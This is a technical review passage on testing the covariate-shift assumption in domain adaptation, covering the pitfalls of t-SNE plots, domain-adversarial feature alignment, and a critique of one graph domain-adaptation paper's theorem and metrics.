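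Pournaderi's theory of weighted curves leads to another check of the covariate-shift assumption, a two-sample diagnostic that the paper lists among the theory's consequences. The curves describe a score, such as the size of a model's error on each case. Under covariate shift, weighting the source scores by the density ratio reproduces the distribution of scores in the target. Someone with target labels can therefore measure the largest gap between the weighted source curve and the actual target curve, as in a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Pournaderi also proves that when the weights are estimated, a bootstrap has to re-estimate them in every round, because keeping them fixed misstates the uncertainty.

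This comparison relies on both a stable $p(y|x)$ and correct weights, and a small gap confirms neither. Suppose 70% of the target hospital's patients are old, but the estimated weights imply only 35%. With the source's disease rates of 10% for the young and 40% for the old, the predicted rate is 0.65 × 10% + 0.35 × 40% = 20.5%. If only 25% of old patients at the target are ill, the actual rate is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 25%, which is also 20.5%. The two rates match even though the weights are wrong and the covariate-shift assumption is false.

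## t-SNE plots of raw features

Besides computing a label-agreement score, Tai and colleagues plotted their data with t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) to look for signs that $p(y|x)$ had changed. t-SNE places points with thousands of coordinates on a plane so that similar points tend to land close together. The plot requires no density ratio or fitted model of the labels, but it has no defined false-alarm rate because the result depends on what the viewer notices.

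### How t-SNE places the points

The method has four steps, which van der Maaten and Hinton set out in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008).

1. Turn distances into neighbour probabilities. Centre a bell curve of width $\sigma_i$ on each point $x_i$, and let the probability that $x_i$ picks $x_j$ as its neighbour be
$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}.$$
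2. Choose each $\sigma_i$ so that every point has the same perplexity, $2^{H_i}$, where $H_i = -\sum_j p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i}$. Perplexity is roughly the number of neighbours that count, and the user sets it, typically between 5 and 50.
3. Average the two directions to get one similarity per pair, $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i}+p_{i|j})/2n$, where $n$ is the number of points. For positions $y_i$ on the plane (not labels, in this formula), define the similarity with a heavier-tailed curve:
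$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\|y_k-y_l\|^2)^{-1}}.$$
4. Start from random positions and move the points step by step to reduce the KL divergence $\sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\log(p_{ij}/q_{ij})$.

To illustrate the first two steps, suppose a point has three others at squared distances of 1, 2 and 4, and $\sigma_i = 1$. Their probabilities of being picked as its neighbour are 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. The perplexity is 2.6 rather than 3 because the farthest point counts as less than a full neighbour.

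The third step uses a heavier tail because a plane has too little room to preserve all the distances between points. In ten dimensions, 11 points can all be equally far from one another, but on a plane only three can. At a distance of 3, the bell curve $e^{-d^2}$ has fallen to about 0.0001 and the heavy-tailed curve only to 0.1, so t-SNE can place moderately dissimilar points far apart and leave gaps between groups.

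Van der Maaten and Hinton explain that the KL divergence gives a large penalty for drawing similar points far apart but only a small one for drawing dissimilar points close together. This is a problem when checking covariate shift, because the viewer assumes that points close together on the plot have similar inputs.

### Reading a plot as a check

A t-SNE plot can show which source cases resemble which target cases only if both domains are embedded in the same run, because separate runs have no common coordinates. The algorithm does not use the labels or domains, so the analyst adds them to the plot afterwards, usually showing labels by colour and domains by marker shape.

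The viewer then looks for regions where both shapes occur. If the crosses (source) there are mostly red and the circles (target) mostly blue, similar inputs seem to have different labels in the two domains, which suggests conditional shift. If the colours are mixed in about the same proportions for both shapes, the plot is consistent with covariate shift. A region with only one shape suggests a lack of overlap, and its colours cannot be used to judge whether the conditionals agree.

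### The plots of citations and blogs

Tai and colleagues made one such plot for Citationv1 and DBLPv7, and another for Blog1 and Blog2, two social networks of bloggers. The blog inputs record which of 8,189 keywords appear in each blogger's self-description, and the label is one of six groups. Each plot shows only "two dominant classes" and a random sample of nodes, 10% for the citation data and 20% for the blogs.

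The paper says that the two classes are "not well-separated" because the features are raw, but that nearby points have similar colours in both domains. It reports no noticeable shift in $p(y|x)$.

The citation plot is small, with roughly 450 papers from Citationv1 and 300 from DBLPv7 if the 10% applied to both networks. The appendix does not name the two topics. Topic 2 is the largest in both networks, but the second largest is topic 1 in Citationv1 and topic 3 in DBLPv7. When the networks are combined, topics 1 and 3 differ by no more than about ten papers.

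Either choice leaves out nearly half of the papers, and dropping classes can hide a conditional shift even among the remaining topics. Suppose that in the source, half the titles of a certain kind are topic 1 and half are topic 2. In the target, a quarter are topic 1, a quarter are topic 2 and half are security. After the security papers are removed, the plot shows an even mix of two colours in both domains.

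"Similar colours" also needs a baseline, because with two topics of these sizes, a Citationv1 paper and a DBLPv7 paper picked at random have the same colour about half the time. Tai and colleagues shuffled the labels for their numerical score but don't show a plot with shuffled labels.

The blog plot is even harder to interpret. Their adaptation method put only 39% of bloggers in the right group when it learned from Blog1 and predicted Blog2, and 44% in the other direction. The keywords may be only weakly related to a blogger's group, or the relationship may differ between the two networks. If the keywords are weakly informative, the colours are mixed everywhere whether or not the relationship differs.

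### Why mixed classes hide a change

Suppose a patch of the plot has 20 source papers and 20 target papers, and the probability of red is 50% in the source and 65% in the target. We expect 10 red crosses and 13 red circles. But if the probability were 50% in both domains, a gap of three or more would occur 43% of the time. The 300 DBLPv7 papers would fill 15 patches of this size, and about six of them would have such a gap by chance, so a reader could not pick out a real change of 15 percentage points by eye.

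The same change is easier to see where one colour dominates. If the probability of red falls from 95% in the source to 80% in the target, the expected counts of red among 20 points from each are 19 and 16. If the probability is 95% in both, the counts differ by three or more only 7% of the time. The plot is therefore least sensitive where the classes are mixed, as Tai and colleagues say they are in their plot.

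A reader of a t-SNE plot can miss even a reversal in which label is more likely. Suppose a region contains 20 source points (crosses) and 20 target points (circles), and the probability of red is 60% in the source and 40% in the target. We then expect 12 red crosses and 8 red circles, but a gap of four or more would occur 27% of the time even if both probabilities were 50%, so the reader can't reliably tell the reversal from chance. A majority vote among 128 neighbours would almost always detect it.

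Sampling makes this problem worse. In a 10% sample, a paper's closest match in the other network has a one-in-ten chance of appearing on the plot. The closest match that does appear is typically about the tenth closest in the full data, so the viewer compares titles that have less in common.

### What the plane preserves

t-SNE does have a guarantee in its favour. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, showed that it recovers clusters that are well separated in the original data. Raw title words do not form such clusters, judging by the plot, so the guarantee offers little comfort here.

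A two-dimensional plot cannot always show which points are neighbours. Suppose a survey paper's title resembles six other titles, no two of which resemble each other. The plot would need to place all six within some distance $r$ of the survey and more than $r$ from one another, but only five points can be arranged this way on a plane.

In *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) prove that for nearly all networks of neighbours on $n$ points, the number of dimensions needed to keep neighbours close and non-neighbours apart grows like $\log n$. They conclude that two-dimensional plots are "doomed to misrepresent" part of the neighbourhood structure.

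That conclusion is a little stronger than their main theorem supports at ordinary sample sizes. If every neighbour has to be closer than every non-neighbour, the theorem's explicit bound rules out the plane only above about a million points. They also cite an older, much more restrictive result for ordinary Euclidean space, which shows that most networks on 750 points need at least 50 dimensions. But in most networks about half of all pairs are neighbours, which makes them very different from a set of paper titles. Errors among neighbours are therefore likely, but these theorems do not show how many to expect in the citation plot.

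#### Distances and clusters

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that the plot does not reveal how strongly the original data are clustered. This is because adding a constant $C$ to every squared distance leaves $p_{j|i}$ unchanged. Each exponential in the formula for $p_{j|i}$ is multiplied by $e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}$, which cancels because it appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator.

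Suppose the squared distance between points is 1 within a cluster and 4 between clusters, so points in different clusters are twice as far apart as points in the same one. Adding 100 to every squared distance gives 101 and 104, which makes points in different clusters only 1.5% farther apart than points in the same one. Yet t-SNE produces exactly the same plots from both datasets.

Their theorem measures separation with the silhouette score, which compares a point's average distance to its own cluster with its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is at most 1, and about 0 when the clusters are barely distinct. In the example it falls from 0.5 to below 0.02. For any dataset with given clusters and any factor between 0 and 1, there is another dataset whose score is the original score multiplied by that factor and whose possible t-SNE plots are identical at every perplexity.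 Bergam and colleagues also built such a dataset for measurements of 2,638 cells.

This result is less damaging for checking covariate shift than it sounds, because the impostor has the same neighbours in the same order, so comparing the labels of neighbours gives the same answer. However, the plot does not show whether those neighbours are any more alike than two random cases. If they are not, there is little reason to expect them to have similar label probabilities.

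#### Instability

The paper also proves that any two plots t-SNE can produce from $n$ points can come from two datasets with almost the same distances between points. This happens when all points are nearly equally far apart, as is common in many dimensions. For example, if each title is a vector of 0s and 1s marking which words it contains, two eight-word titles have a squared distance of 16 if they share no words and 14 if they share one.

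A single added point can also hide clusters in a plot. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two bell-shaped clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the clusters cleanly. They then added one point at the overall mean. It became the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the two clusters disappeared from the plot.

Very short titles could play this role in citation data, because they tend to be close to many other titles in Euclidean distance, regardless of topic. If the sample includes a few such titles, t-SNE will pull many unrelated papers towards them.

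These are worst cases, and typical points have much less effect. In *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024) deleted single points from two simulated and two real datasets with 1,000 to 5,000 points. On average, the layouts changed by 3% to 7% of their overall size.

#### Probabilities

Liu and colleagues found a t-SNE distortion that is directly relevant to $p(y|x)$. They used t-SNE to plot a trained classifier's features of CIFAR-10 photographs. The classifier gave some images substantial probability of belonging to more than one class, but t-SNE put many of these ambiguous images into well-separated clusters, where they looked like clear examples of one class.

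This happens because an input's best position on the plane can jump from one cluster to another as the input moves gradually between their centres. An input with a 50% chance of each label may therefore sit among inputs with a 95% chance of one label. Ambiguous inputs are also the ones whose $p(y|x)$ changes most when two networks have different topic shares.

Low perplexity also breaks smooth data into small, spurious clumps. In the covariate-shift check, a clump that happens to contain both red crosses and blue circles could look like a local conditional shift.

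#### Density and outliers

t-SNE tends to even out differences in density because $\sigma_i$ is larger where points are sparse, so a group that looks tight on the plot may not be tight in the data. The mix of crosses and circles within a small area is more reliable, since it depends on which points are neighbours.

Outliers are a bigger problem because they affect overlap. The averaging in the third step gives every point a total similarity of at least $1/2n$ to the others, however far away it is, so t-SNE places it near other points. Bergam and colleagues prove that, for large samples, the gap between one point and the rest in a finished plot can't exceed about 3.3 times the width of the rest (or 3.3 units, if the rest are less than one unit wide). In practice, they seldom saw a gap above 0.2 times the width.

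They illustrate this with 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent. t-SNE mixed the frauds with the other records, whereas principal component analysis (PCA), which projects the data onto the directions in which they vary most, kept most of the frauds separate. t-SNE may likewise place a target case among source cases even if the source contains nothing like it. The two domains then appear to overlap where they do not, so comparing their colours there is meaningless.

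### How researchers use these plots

Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 papers on visual analysis that project data onto a plane in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*. Of these papers, 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP, a newer method with similar aims, and 44% gave no reason for their choice. Jeon and colleagues conclude from earlier evaluations that t-SNE suits finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, but not judging distances between points or clusters, the density of clusters or how well classes are separated. Many of the papers used it for those judgements anyway.

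Their verdict on outliers rests partly on a user study in which people identified outliers best with t-SNE and UMAP. It conflicts with that of Bergam and colleagues, who call t-SNE the wrong tool for detecting outliers. Both findings can be true, because a point may stand out from a cluster on the plot but appear much closer to it than it really is, and the real distance matters for judging overlap.

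Tai and colleagues used the plot to compare the labels of neighbours, which is on the list of suitable uses, but using it to confirm an assumption is a problem. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) finds that scientists often use projections for confirmation as well as exploration, in ways that may lead to biased or spurious readings.

Jeon and colleagues also interviewed 12 researchers who use these methods. Eight had tuned the settings by hand to get a plot that was easy to interpret or looked good, with well-separated classes or clusters. Van der Maaten and Hinton considered it fairly harmless to pick the best of several runs, because the purpose is to see structure in the data at hand. That is reasonable for exploration, but someone who makes ten plots and publishes the one with the best-matched colours has selected evidence for covariate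 shift. Tai and colleagues do not report their perplexity or the number of runs.

### What people find by looking

In *Contrastive Identification of Covariate Shift in Image Data*, Olson, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) tested how well people notice changes between two sets of face photographs. Participants compared similar old and new images side by side, with a UMAP plot of the new images (not a t-SNE plot) as an aid, and looked for features that were more common in the new images. No labels were involved, so the study concerned changes in $p(x)$, not $p(y|x)$.

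The 60 participants each did two tasks of 10 to 20 minutes. In one task, the new images included more glasses, smiles and neckties, and in the other, they included more hats and facial hair. The old set had 5,000 images, and the new set had 9,000 images without the change and 1,000 with it.

The design was two by two. Half of the participants worked with image features from a standard classifier, and the other half with features from a network trained to estimate the density ratio. Each participant did one task by choosing a suspicious image and viewing its nearest neighbours, and the other by browsing ready-made clusters. That put 15 people in each combination for each task. The numbers who found each change were:

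| Change in the images | Neighbours, standard features | Clusters, standard features | Neighbours, density-ratio features | Clusters, density-ratio features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 4 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Smiles | 6 | 7 | 13 | 7 |
| Neckties | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Hats | 14 | 14 | 15 | 15 |
| Facial hair | 6 | 1 | 6 | 2 |

Nearly everyone noticed the hats, but only 9 of 60 people noticed the neckties and 15 noticed the facial hair. Looking at neighbours with density-ratio features worked best overall. In the first task, people who did this found 53% of the real changes, and 85% of the changes they reported were real. People who browsed clusters of standard features found 27% of the real changes and reported an average of 1.8 changes each that did not exist.

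The participants missed many of the changes, even though they knew what to look for, the software showed them the most suspicious images first, and neckties are easy to recognise. Looking for conditional shift on a t-SNE plot is probably harder, because the viewer sees dots instead of images and has to compare proportions of colours in many places, but the study did not test this. Every task contained a real change, so the results also do not show how often people would report a change when there was none.

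### Making a plot more informative

The easiest safeguard is to run t-SNE with several random seeds and perplexities, chosen in advance, and to publish all the plots. A pattern that appears in only one of them is probably an artefact. Liu and colleagues offer a score that detects spurious clumps, and recommend plotting it against perplexity and using a perplexity at or above the point where the curve levels off. Perplexity also has to suit the sample size, since 30 neighbours in a 10% sample cover about as wide a region as 300 in the full data.

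The plot should show all classes. If five colours are too many to read, one can draw five copies of the same layout and highlight one topic in each. Papers on the other topics stay in grey, so a shift from topic 1 to security appears as a change in the share of highlighted points.

Comparing the real plot with copies that have redrawn labels would turn the inspection into a test. The analyst redraws both networks' labels 19 times from a shared model of $p(y|x)$ and colours one copy of the plot with each set. The layout can stay fixed because t-SNE ignores labels. A colleague who has not seen the data then picks the odd one out of the 20 plots. If covariate shift holds and the model is right, the colleague has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot. Planting a change of known size in one of the copies shows whether people can see it.

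The two networks should also be compared in the original feature space, using the topic shares among each paper's nearest neighbours in each network. The difference between those shares does not depend on the t-SNE layout. The points can be coloured by this difference instead of by raw label, so that the plot shows where the differences are concentrated and someone can read the titles of the papers there.

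## t-SNE plots of learned features

Researchers often run t-SNE on a trained network's features $z = f(x)$ instead of the raw inputs $x$. If nearby source and target points on such a plot have the same colour, that is evidence about $p(y|z)$, not $p(y|x)$, and either conditional can change while the other stays the same. Many networks are also trained to produce similar features in the two domains, so overlap on the plot may show only that this training worked.

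### Training that rewards overlap

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, describe the best-known method of this kind, usually called DANN. Three networks learn together. A feature extractor computes $z$, a label predictor learns to predict source labels from $z$, and a domain classifier tries to tell from $z$ whether an input came from the source or the target. The domain classifier minimises its own loss, while the extractor minimises

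$$L_{\text{label}} - \lambda L_{\text{domain}}.$$

The extractor therefore does well when its features predict source labels and confuse the domain classifier. Neither term involves target labels.

Ganin and colleagues found that in their image experiments, target accuracy tended to be high when the domains overlapped on t-SNE plots. But they needed target labels to discover this, and the overlap would have looked the same whatever those labels were.

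A plot is also a crude way to measure overlap. One can instead train a new domain classifier on the final features and convert its error rate $\epsilon$ on held-out cases into the distance $2(1-2\epsilon)$. This distance is 0 for random guessing and 2 for a perfect classifier. An error rate of 40% gives a distance of 0.4, and a viewer could easily miss that difference between domains in a plot.

### Plots of papers and nebulae

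Tai and colleagues plotted the features their model learned for two tasks, DBLPv7 to Citationv1 and ACMv9 to Citationv1, using a random 20% of the papers. They write that they "cannot distinguish the two domains at all" in either the marginal or the conditional distributions, and conclude that the model has aligned both.

Their training objective includes an adversarial critic, a version of the domain classifier, so the overlap is unsurprising. The matching colours are more informative, because the model never saw the Citationv1 topics. But if $p(z)$ and $p(y|z)$ were both the same in the two networks, any classifier that uses $z$ would have the same error rate in both. The model mislabels about 22% of Citationv1 papers when it learns from DBLPv7. Testing the claim would require comparing this with its error on DBLPv7 papers left out of training, but Tai and colleagues trained on every DBLPv7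 paper. Equal $p(z)$ and $p(y|z)$ would also make the topic shares equal, but topic 2 has 33% of the labels in DBLPv7 and 26% in Citationv1.

*Machine learning the gap between real and simulated nebulae* (Belfiore, Ginolfi and colleagues, 2024) used DANN to classify glowing gas clouds. The source data were 2,016 simulated clouds, divided equally among planetary nebulae, supernova remnants and regions around young stars. The target data were 15,652 observed clouds. Each input consisted of five brightness ratios between spectral lines.

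On the t-SNE plot of these ratios, the observed star-forming regions and planetary nebulae fell into gaps between the simulated ones, and the remnants overlapped only partly. On the plot of DANN's features, observed and simulated clouds largely shared the same clusters, especially after Belfiore and colleagues added noise to the simulations. Accuracy on the observed clouds rose as well:

| Network | Without noise | With noise |
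|---|---|---|
| Trained on simulations only | 67% | 82% |
| DANN | 73% | 90% |

Better overlap and better accuracy went together here, and DANN misclassified the observed clouds that landed in the wrong cluster. However, noise alone helped more than DANN alone. The labels are also not fully independent of the source, because earlier researchers assigned them by comparing the observed clouds with similar simulations.

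### How $p(y|z)$ can change when $p(y|x)$ does not

For a domain $d$, the probability of a label given the features is an average over all the inputs that have those features:

$$p_d(y|z) = \sum_x p_d(y|x,z)\,p_d(x|z) = \sum_x p(y|x)\,p_d(x|z).$$

The second step uses the covariate-shift assumption and the fact that $z$ adds no information once $x$ is known. The weight $p_d(x|z)$ is the share of input $x$ among the cases in domain $d$ with features $z$. It depends on $p_d(x)$, which changes under covariate shift.

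Suppose two inputs have $p(1|x)$ of 0.9 and 0.1 in both domains, and the network gives them the same $z$. In the source, 80% of the cases with this $z$ are the first input and 20% are the second, so

$$p_s(1|z) = 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74.$$

In the target, the shares are 20% and 80%, and $p_t(1|z) = 0.26$. A classifier that uses $z$ and predicts 1 is wrong 26% of the time in the source and 74% in the target. One that uses $x$ would be wrong only 10% of the time in both domains. If these are the only two inputs, every case has the same features, so the domains overlap perfectly.

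The covariate-shift assumption can also fail for the inputs but hold for the learned features. Suppose two inputs map to the same feature value $z$ and are equally common in both domains, with $p(1|x)$ of 0.9 and 0.1 in the source and 0.1 and 0.9 in the target. The assumption is badly violated for the inputs, but $p(1|z)$ is 0.5 in both domains. Matching colours on a plot of learned features therefore do not show that the assumption holds for the inputs.

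*Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives a formula for the bias that arises when someone reweights source cases by their features instead of their inputs. For a quantity $m$, such as a model's error on a case, it can be written as

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{Cov}_s(w(x),\,m \mid z)\big],$$

where $w(x)$ is the density ratio. The bias can have either sign. It is zero if, among inputs with the same features, those that are more common in the target do not have systematically higher or lower values of $m$. With $m$ equal to the label, the bias in the example is 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48.

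### When stability carries over

If $z$ is invertible, each value of $z$ comes from a single input, so $p(y|z)$ equals $p(y|x)$ and is just as stable across domains. But an invertible $z$ also keeps any information in $x$ that distinguishes the domains. As a compromise, Johansson and colleagues suggest penalising features from which a network cannot reconstruct the input well.

Stability also carries over if $z$ keeps all the information about the label, meaning that all inputs with the same $z$ have the same $p(y|x)$. The weights in the average then don't matter, because the values being averaged are equal. Features that record a patient's age in years instead of days would meet this condition if the risk of disease did not vary within a year.

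A third possibility is that the mix of inputs behind each $z$ is the same in both domains. Adversarial training works against this because it pushes $p(z)$ to match across domains, and if both the mix and $p(z)$ match, then $p_s(x) = p_t(x)$ and the inputs never shifted. So when training aligns two domains whose inputs differ, a stable $p(y|z)$ generally depends on $z$ having kept the label information.

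To help check this, one can train one classifier on $x$ and another on $z$ using source data, then compare how well their predicted probabilities fit held-out source labels. If the classifier trained on $x$ is clearly better, $z$ has lost information. In the example above, the source error rates are 10% with $x$ and 26% with $z$, so the loss is easy to see.

*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) has a similar example with continuous inputs. The label depends only on $x_1$, which tends to be larger in the target, but the network keeps only $x_2$ as its feature $z$, and $x_2$ has the same distribution in both domains. If the label is nearly always 1 for $x_1 > 1/2$ and nearly always 0 below, and the target density is $1 + 0.8(2x_1 - 1)$, then $p(1|z)$ is 50% in the source and about 70% in the target. Reweighting by the features changes nothing because their density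 ratio is 1 everywhere, though the source error of 50% would at least be a warning.

### Perfect alignment, zero source error and total target error

If the source and target inputs don't overlap, there may be no warning. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, show this with a single input variable. Source inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 0 and target inputs from 1 to 2. Covariate shift holds because the same rule labels both domains, with a label of 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 and 0 elsewhere.

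Let the features be $z = x + 1$ for inputs up to 0 and $z = x - 1$ for positive inputs. In both domains, $z$ spreads evenly from 0 to 1, so no domain classifier can do better than guessing. But the label is 1 for $z$ above 1/2 in the source and for $z$ below 1/2 in the target. The source and target error rates of any classifier that uses $z$ therefore add up to 100%, so a classifier that makes no errors in the source is always wrong in the target.

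This is an extreme case of the mixing formula. Each $z$ can come from two inputs, $z - 1$ and $z + 1$, and all the weight is on $z - 1$ in the source and on $z + 1$ in the target.

Adaptation lowered target accuracy here. A cut-off at −1/2, learned from the raw source inputs, would label every target input 1 and be right half the time.

A small change to the features would have fixed the problem. If $z = 2 - x$ for positive inputs, the alignment is still perfect, but the label is 1 for $z$ above 1/2 in both domains, so one classifier is always right. Both sets of features have the same source error and the same overlap, so the training objective does not favor the good one. A t-SNE plot without target labels does not distinguish them either. A plot with target labels would clearly show the reversal, but anyone who has those labels can compute the target error directly.

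### Different label shares

Alignment also causes errors when some labels are more common in one domain. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, a classifier must predict each label equally often in both. Suppose 16% of source patients and 31% of target patients are ill, as in the earlier hospital example. The predictions can match at most one of these rates, so the two error rates add up to at least 15 percentage points. This is true even though the patients' ages explain the whole difference and covariate shift holds. In general,

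$$\text{err}_s + \text{err}_t \;\geq\; d\big(p_s(y),p_t(y)\big) - d\big(p_s(z),p_t(z)\big),$$

where $d$ is total variation distance. Zhao and colleagues prove a similar bound with a different distance. Theirs is weaker in this example, at about 1 percentage point.

The nebula plot doesn't show a remaining difference between the feature distributions because it includes similar numbers of observed clouds from each class. About 80% of the observed clouds are star-forming regions, compared with a third of the simulated ones, so the distance between the label shares is about 0.47. Without noise, DANN's error rates were 3% in the source and 27% in the target, which add up to only 0.30. By the inequality, the feature distributions must still have differed by at least about 0.17.

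For Citationv1 and DBLPv7, the distance between the topic shares is only about 0.08, so this constraint is weak. It is much stronger for the French and Russian papers in Tai and colleagues' other experiment, where the distance is 0.33. They report a performance of 85.15% on the Russian papers, 85.16% of which belong to the largest class. If "performance" means accuracy, a network that gave every paper identical features and always predicted the largest class would do just as well. The French and Russian points in its t-SNE plot would also overlap perfectly.

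Zhao and colleagues trained DANN on four pairs of digit datasets with different label distributions. Target accuracy rose within fewer than 10 iterations, then gradually fell while source accuracy kept improving.

Johansson and colleagues found a similar problem using MNIST as the source and a copy with some digits removed as the target. The source still covered every target image, so ordinary training should have worked well, yet DANN got steadily worse as they removed more digits. They kept DANN's features and refitted only the final classifier, using target labels. The refitted network did almost as well as one trained entirely on target labels. The features had apparently kept the information about the digits, but the relationship between features and labels had changed.

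### Aligning class by class

One response is to align $p(z|y)$ instead of $p(z)$. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) describes a line of work that assumes $p(z|y)$ is stable and extracts features for each class on that basis. Star-forming regions would then have similar features in the simulated and observed domains, but could still make up a different share of each. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) uses the data to choose whether to hold $p(z)$, $p(z|y)$ or $p(y|z)$ fixed.

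As with label shift, $p(y|z)$ can change with the label shares even when $p(z|y)$ is stable. A classifier therefore also has to correct for the label shares, unless the features separate the classes completely.

The larger difficulty is that aligning classes requires target labels. Adaptation methods don't have these, so they use the model's own predictions. In Zhao and colleagues' counterexample, these predictions are all wrong, but the target cases that the model labels 1 have exactly the same features as the source cases with label 1, so class-by-class alignment would leave the errors uncorrected.

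*Towards Conditional Feature Alignment for Cross-Domain Counting* (2025), a paper on counting objects in images, assumes that such predictions are wrong for only a small share of inputs. It notes that even ideal alignment of this kind does not guarantee a lower target error.

Too much alignment can also lower target accuracy. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) varied the strength of a class-by-class alignment penalty from 0 to 10 on PACS, a collection of images in several styles. As the penalty grew, an image's domain became steadily harder to predict from its features, and at 10 the predictions were close to chance. Target accuracy peaked at a moderate penalty and then collapsed, so choosing the penalty that gave the best overlap between domains would probably have meant picking one of the worst models.

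*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) also finds that aligning features conflicts with accuracy when label proportions differ, and proposes aligning them within subspaces to avoid this.

### When alignment helps

According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), adversarial training is appropriate when some representation keeps the label information and discards irrelevant differences between the domains. Johansson and colleagues discuss a case where this is plausible, in which the source is MNIST and the target is MNIST-M, which shows the same kind of digits on top of colour photographs. The shape of the digit determines the label, and the background mostly reveals the domain. Earlier studies achieved target accuracy above 55% with source data alone, above 80% when they added unlabelled target images, and above 95% with target labels.

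Adversarial training can help even when the target data are poor. In *MASH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for classifying mass-shooting risk, "Unknown" entries dominate the target records. Importance weighting and a method that matches correlations between features both failed on these records, but DANN retained some ability to predict the labels. *MASH-Bench* calls this a "positive but modest result" and attributes it to features that both domains share and that still carry information about the label.

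Sener, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Unsupervised Transductive Domain Adaptation*, warned that features with the same distribution in both domains need not separate the target's classes. Instead of aligning the features, they learned a measure of similarity between source and target cases while predicting the target labels. They reached 77% accuracy when transferring from photographs of house numbers to MNIST, compared with 74% for domain-adversarial training. On their t-SNE plot, the target digits formed clear clusters, while the source digits were less well clustered.

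### When the features depend on neighbours

In a citation network, the model computes a paper's features from its own title $x$ and the titles $u$ of the papers linked to it. The mixing formula becomes

$$p_d(y|z) = \sum_{x,u} p_d(y|x,u)\,p_d(x,u|z).$$

The conditional inside the sum is now $p(y|x,u)$. The nearest-neighbour check and the raw-feature plots covered only $p(y|x)$, which can be stable even when $p(y|x,u)$ is not.

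Suppose nodes come in linked pairs, and each node has an independent fair random bit, 0 or 1. In the source, a node's label is 1 if its bit differs from its neighbour's and 0 if the bits are the same. In the target, these labels are reversed. Covariate shift holds given only a node's own bit, because the label is 1 with probability 1/2 in both domains, but given both bits, the source and target labels are always opposite.

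A graph network could easily learn the feature $z$ = XOR of the two bits. This feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both domains, so its source and target distributions align perfectly. A classifier that uses $z$ then has zero error on the source domain but predicts the wrong label for every target example.

This is also a counterexample to Tai and colleagues' theorem that features cannot be independent if $p(y|x)$ is the same in both networks but $p(y|x,u)$ differs. Both conditions hold here, and the bits are still independent.

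The mistake is in one step of the proof. With independent features, Bayes' theorem gives

$$p(y|x,u) = \frac{p(u|x,y)}{p(u)}\,p(y|x),$$

and the proof replaces $p(u|x,y)$ with $p(u)$. Independent features do guarantee that $p(u|x) = p(u)$, but learning the label can still reveal something about the neighbour. In the source, if a node's bit and label are both 0, its neighbour's bit must be 0. The fraction is then 1/0.5 = 2, not 1.

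One could repair the proof by assuming that the label is independent of $u$ given $x$, but this assumption directly implies $p(y|x,u) = p(y|x)$, whether or not the features are independent. If $p(y|x)$ is stable and $p(y|x,u)$ changes, then labels depend on the neighbours' features in at least one of the networks, but we can't infer whether the features depend on one another.

Elsewhere, Tai and colleagues assume that a single function determines each node's label from its own features in both domains. Under this assumption, $u$ is irrelevant, and the theorem's two conditions can never both hold.

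The theorem partly motivated the decorrelation step, which reduces the dependence between nodes' features, but whether the step helps is a separate, empirical question. Adding the step to AdaGCN, an existing method, improved accuracy on all six citation tasks, including from 59% to 69% on the DBLPv7-to-ACMv9 task.

### Class separation and accuracy

Tai and colleagues also measured how well the learned features separate topics in the target. Their intra-class distance ratio compares the average distance between papers on the same topic with the average distance between papers on different topics, so lower is better. The table shows this ratio and micro-F1 for DBLPv7 to Citationv1. Micro-F1 equals accuracy when each paper has one topic. DFT is their method.

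| Method | Intra-class distance ratio (%) | Micro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DFT | 59.43 | 78.45 |
| A2GNN | 71.12 | 78.36 |
| AdaGCN | 72.95 | 65.44 |
| GRADE | 80.58 | 63.32 |
| UDAGCN | 81.09 | 52.90 |
| SpecReg | 83.42 | 64.77 |
| DANN | 94.63 | 50.76 |
| StruRW | 99.73 | 58.92 |
| PairAlign | 99.88 | 62.20 |

The printed formula divides the same-topic distance by the sum of the same-topic and different-topic distances. It would give 50% for features unrelated to topic, and values near 100% only if papers on different topics had almost identical features. The table almost certainly shows the same-topic distance divided by the different-topic distance. If so, StruRW and PairAlign barely separate the topics, which is consistent with their silhouette scores of about −0.02.

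DFT separates the topics much better than A2GNN but is only 0.09 points more accurate, well within the variation between runs. A2GNN and AdaGCN have similar ratios, but their accuracies differ by 13 points. The rank correlation between separation and accuracy is 0.77 across all nine methods but only 0.2 among the bottom six.

The link is weak partly because moving two clusters further apart changes no predictions if every paper stays on the same side of the classifier's boundary. The ratio also uses only target papers and their true topics, so it can't show whether the source classifier assigns each cluster the right topic. In Zhao and colleagues' counterexample, the average distance in the target is 1/6 between cases with the same label and 1/2 between cases with different labels. The ratio is 33%, better than any in the table, but the source classifier gets every target label wrong.

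## How often p(y|x) changes in real datasets

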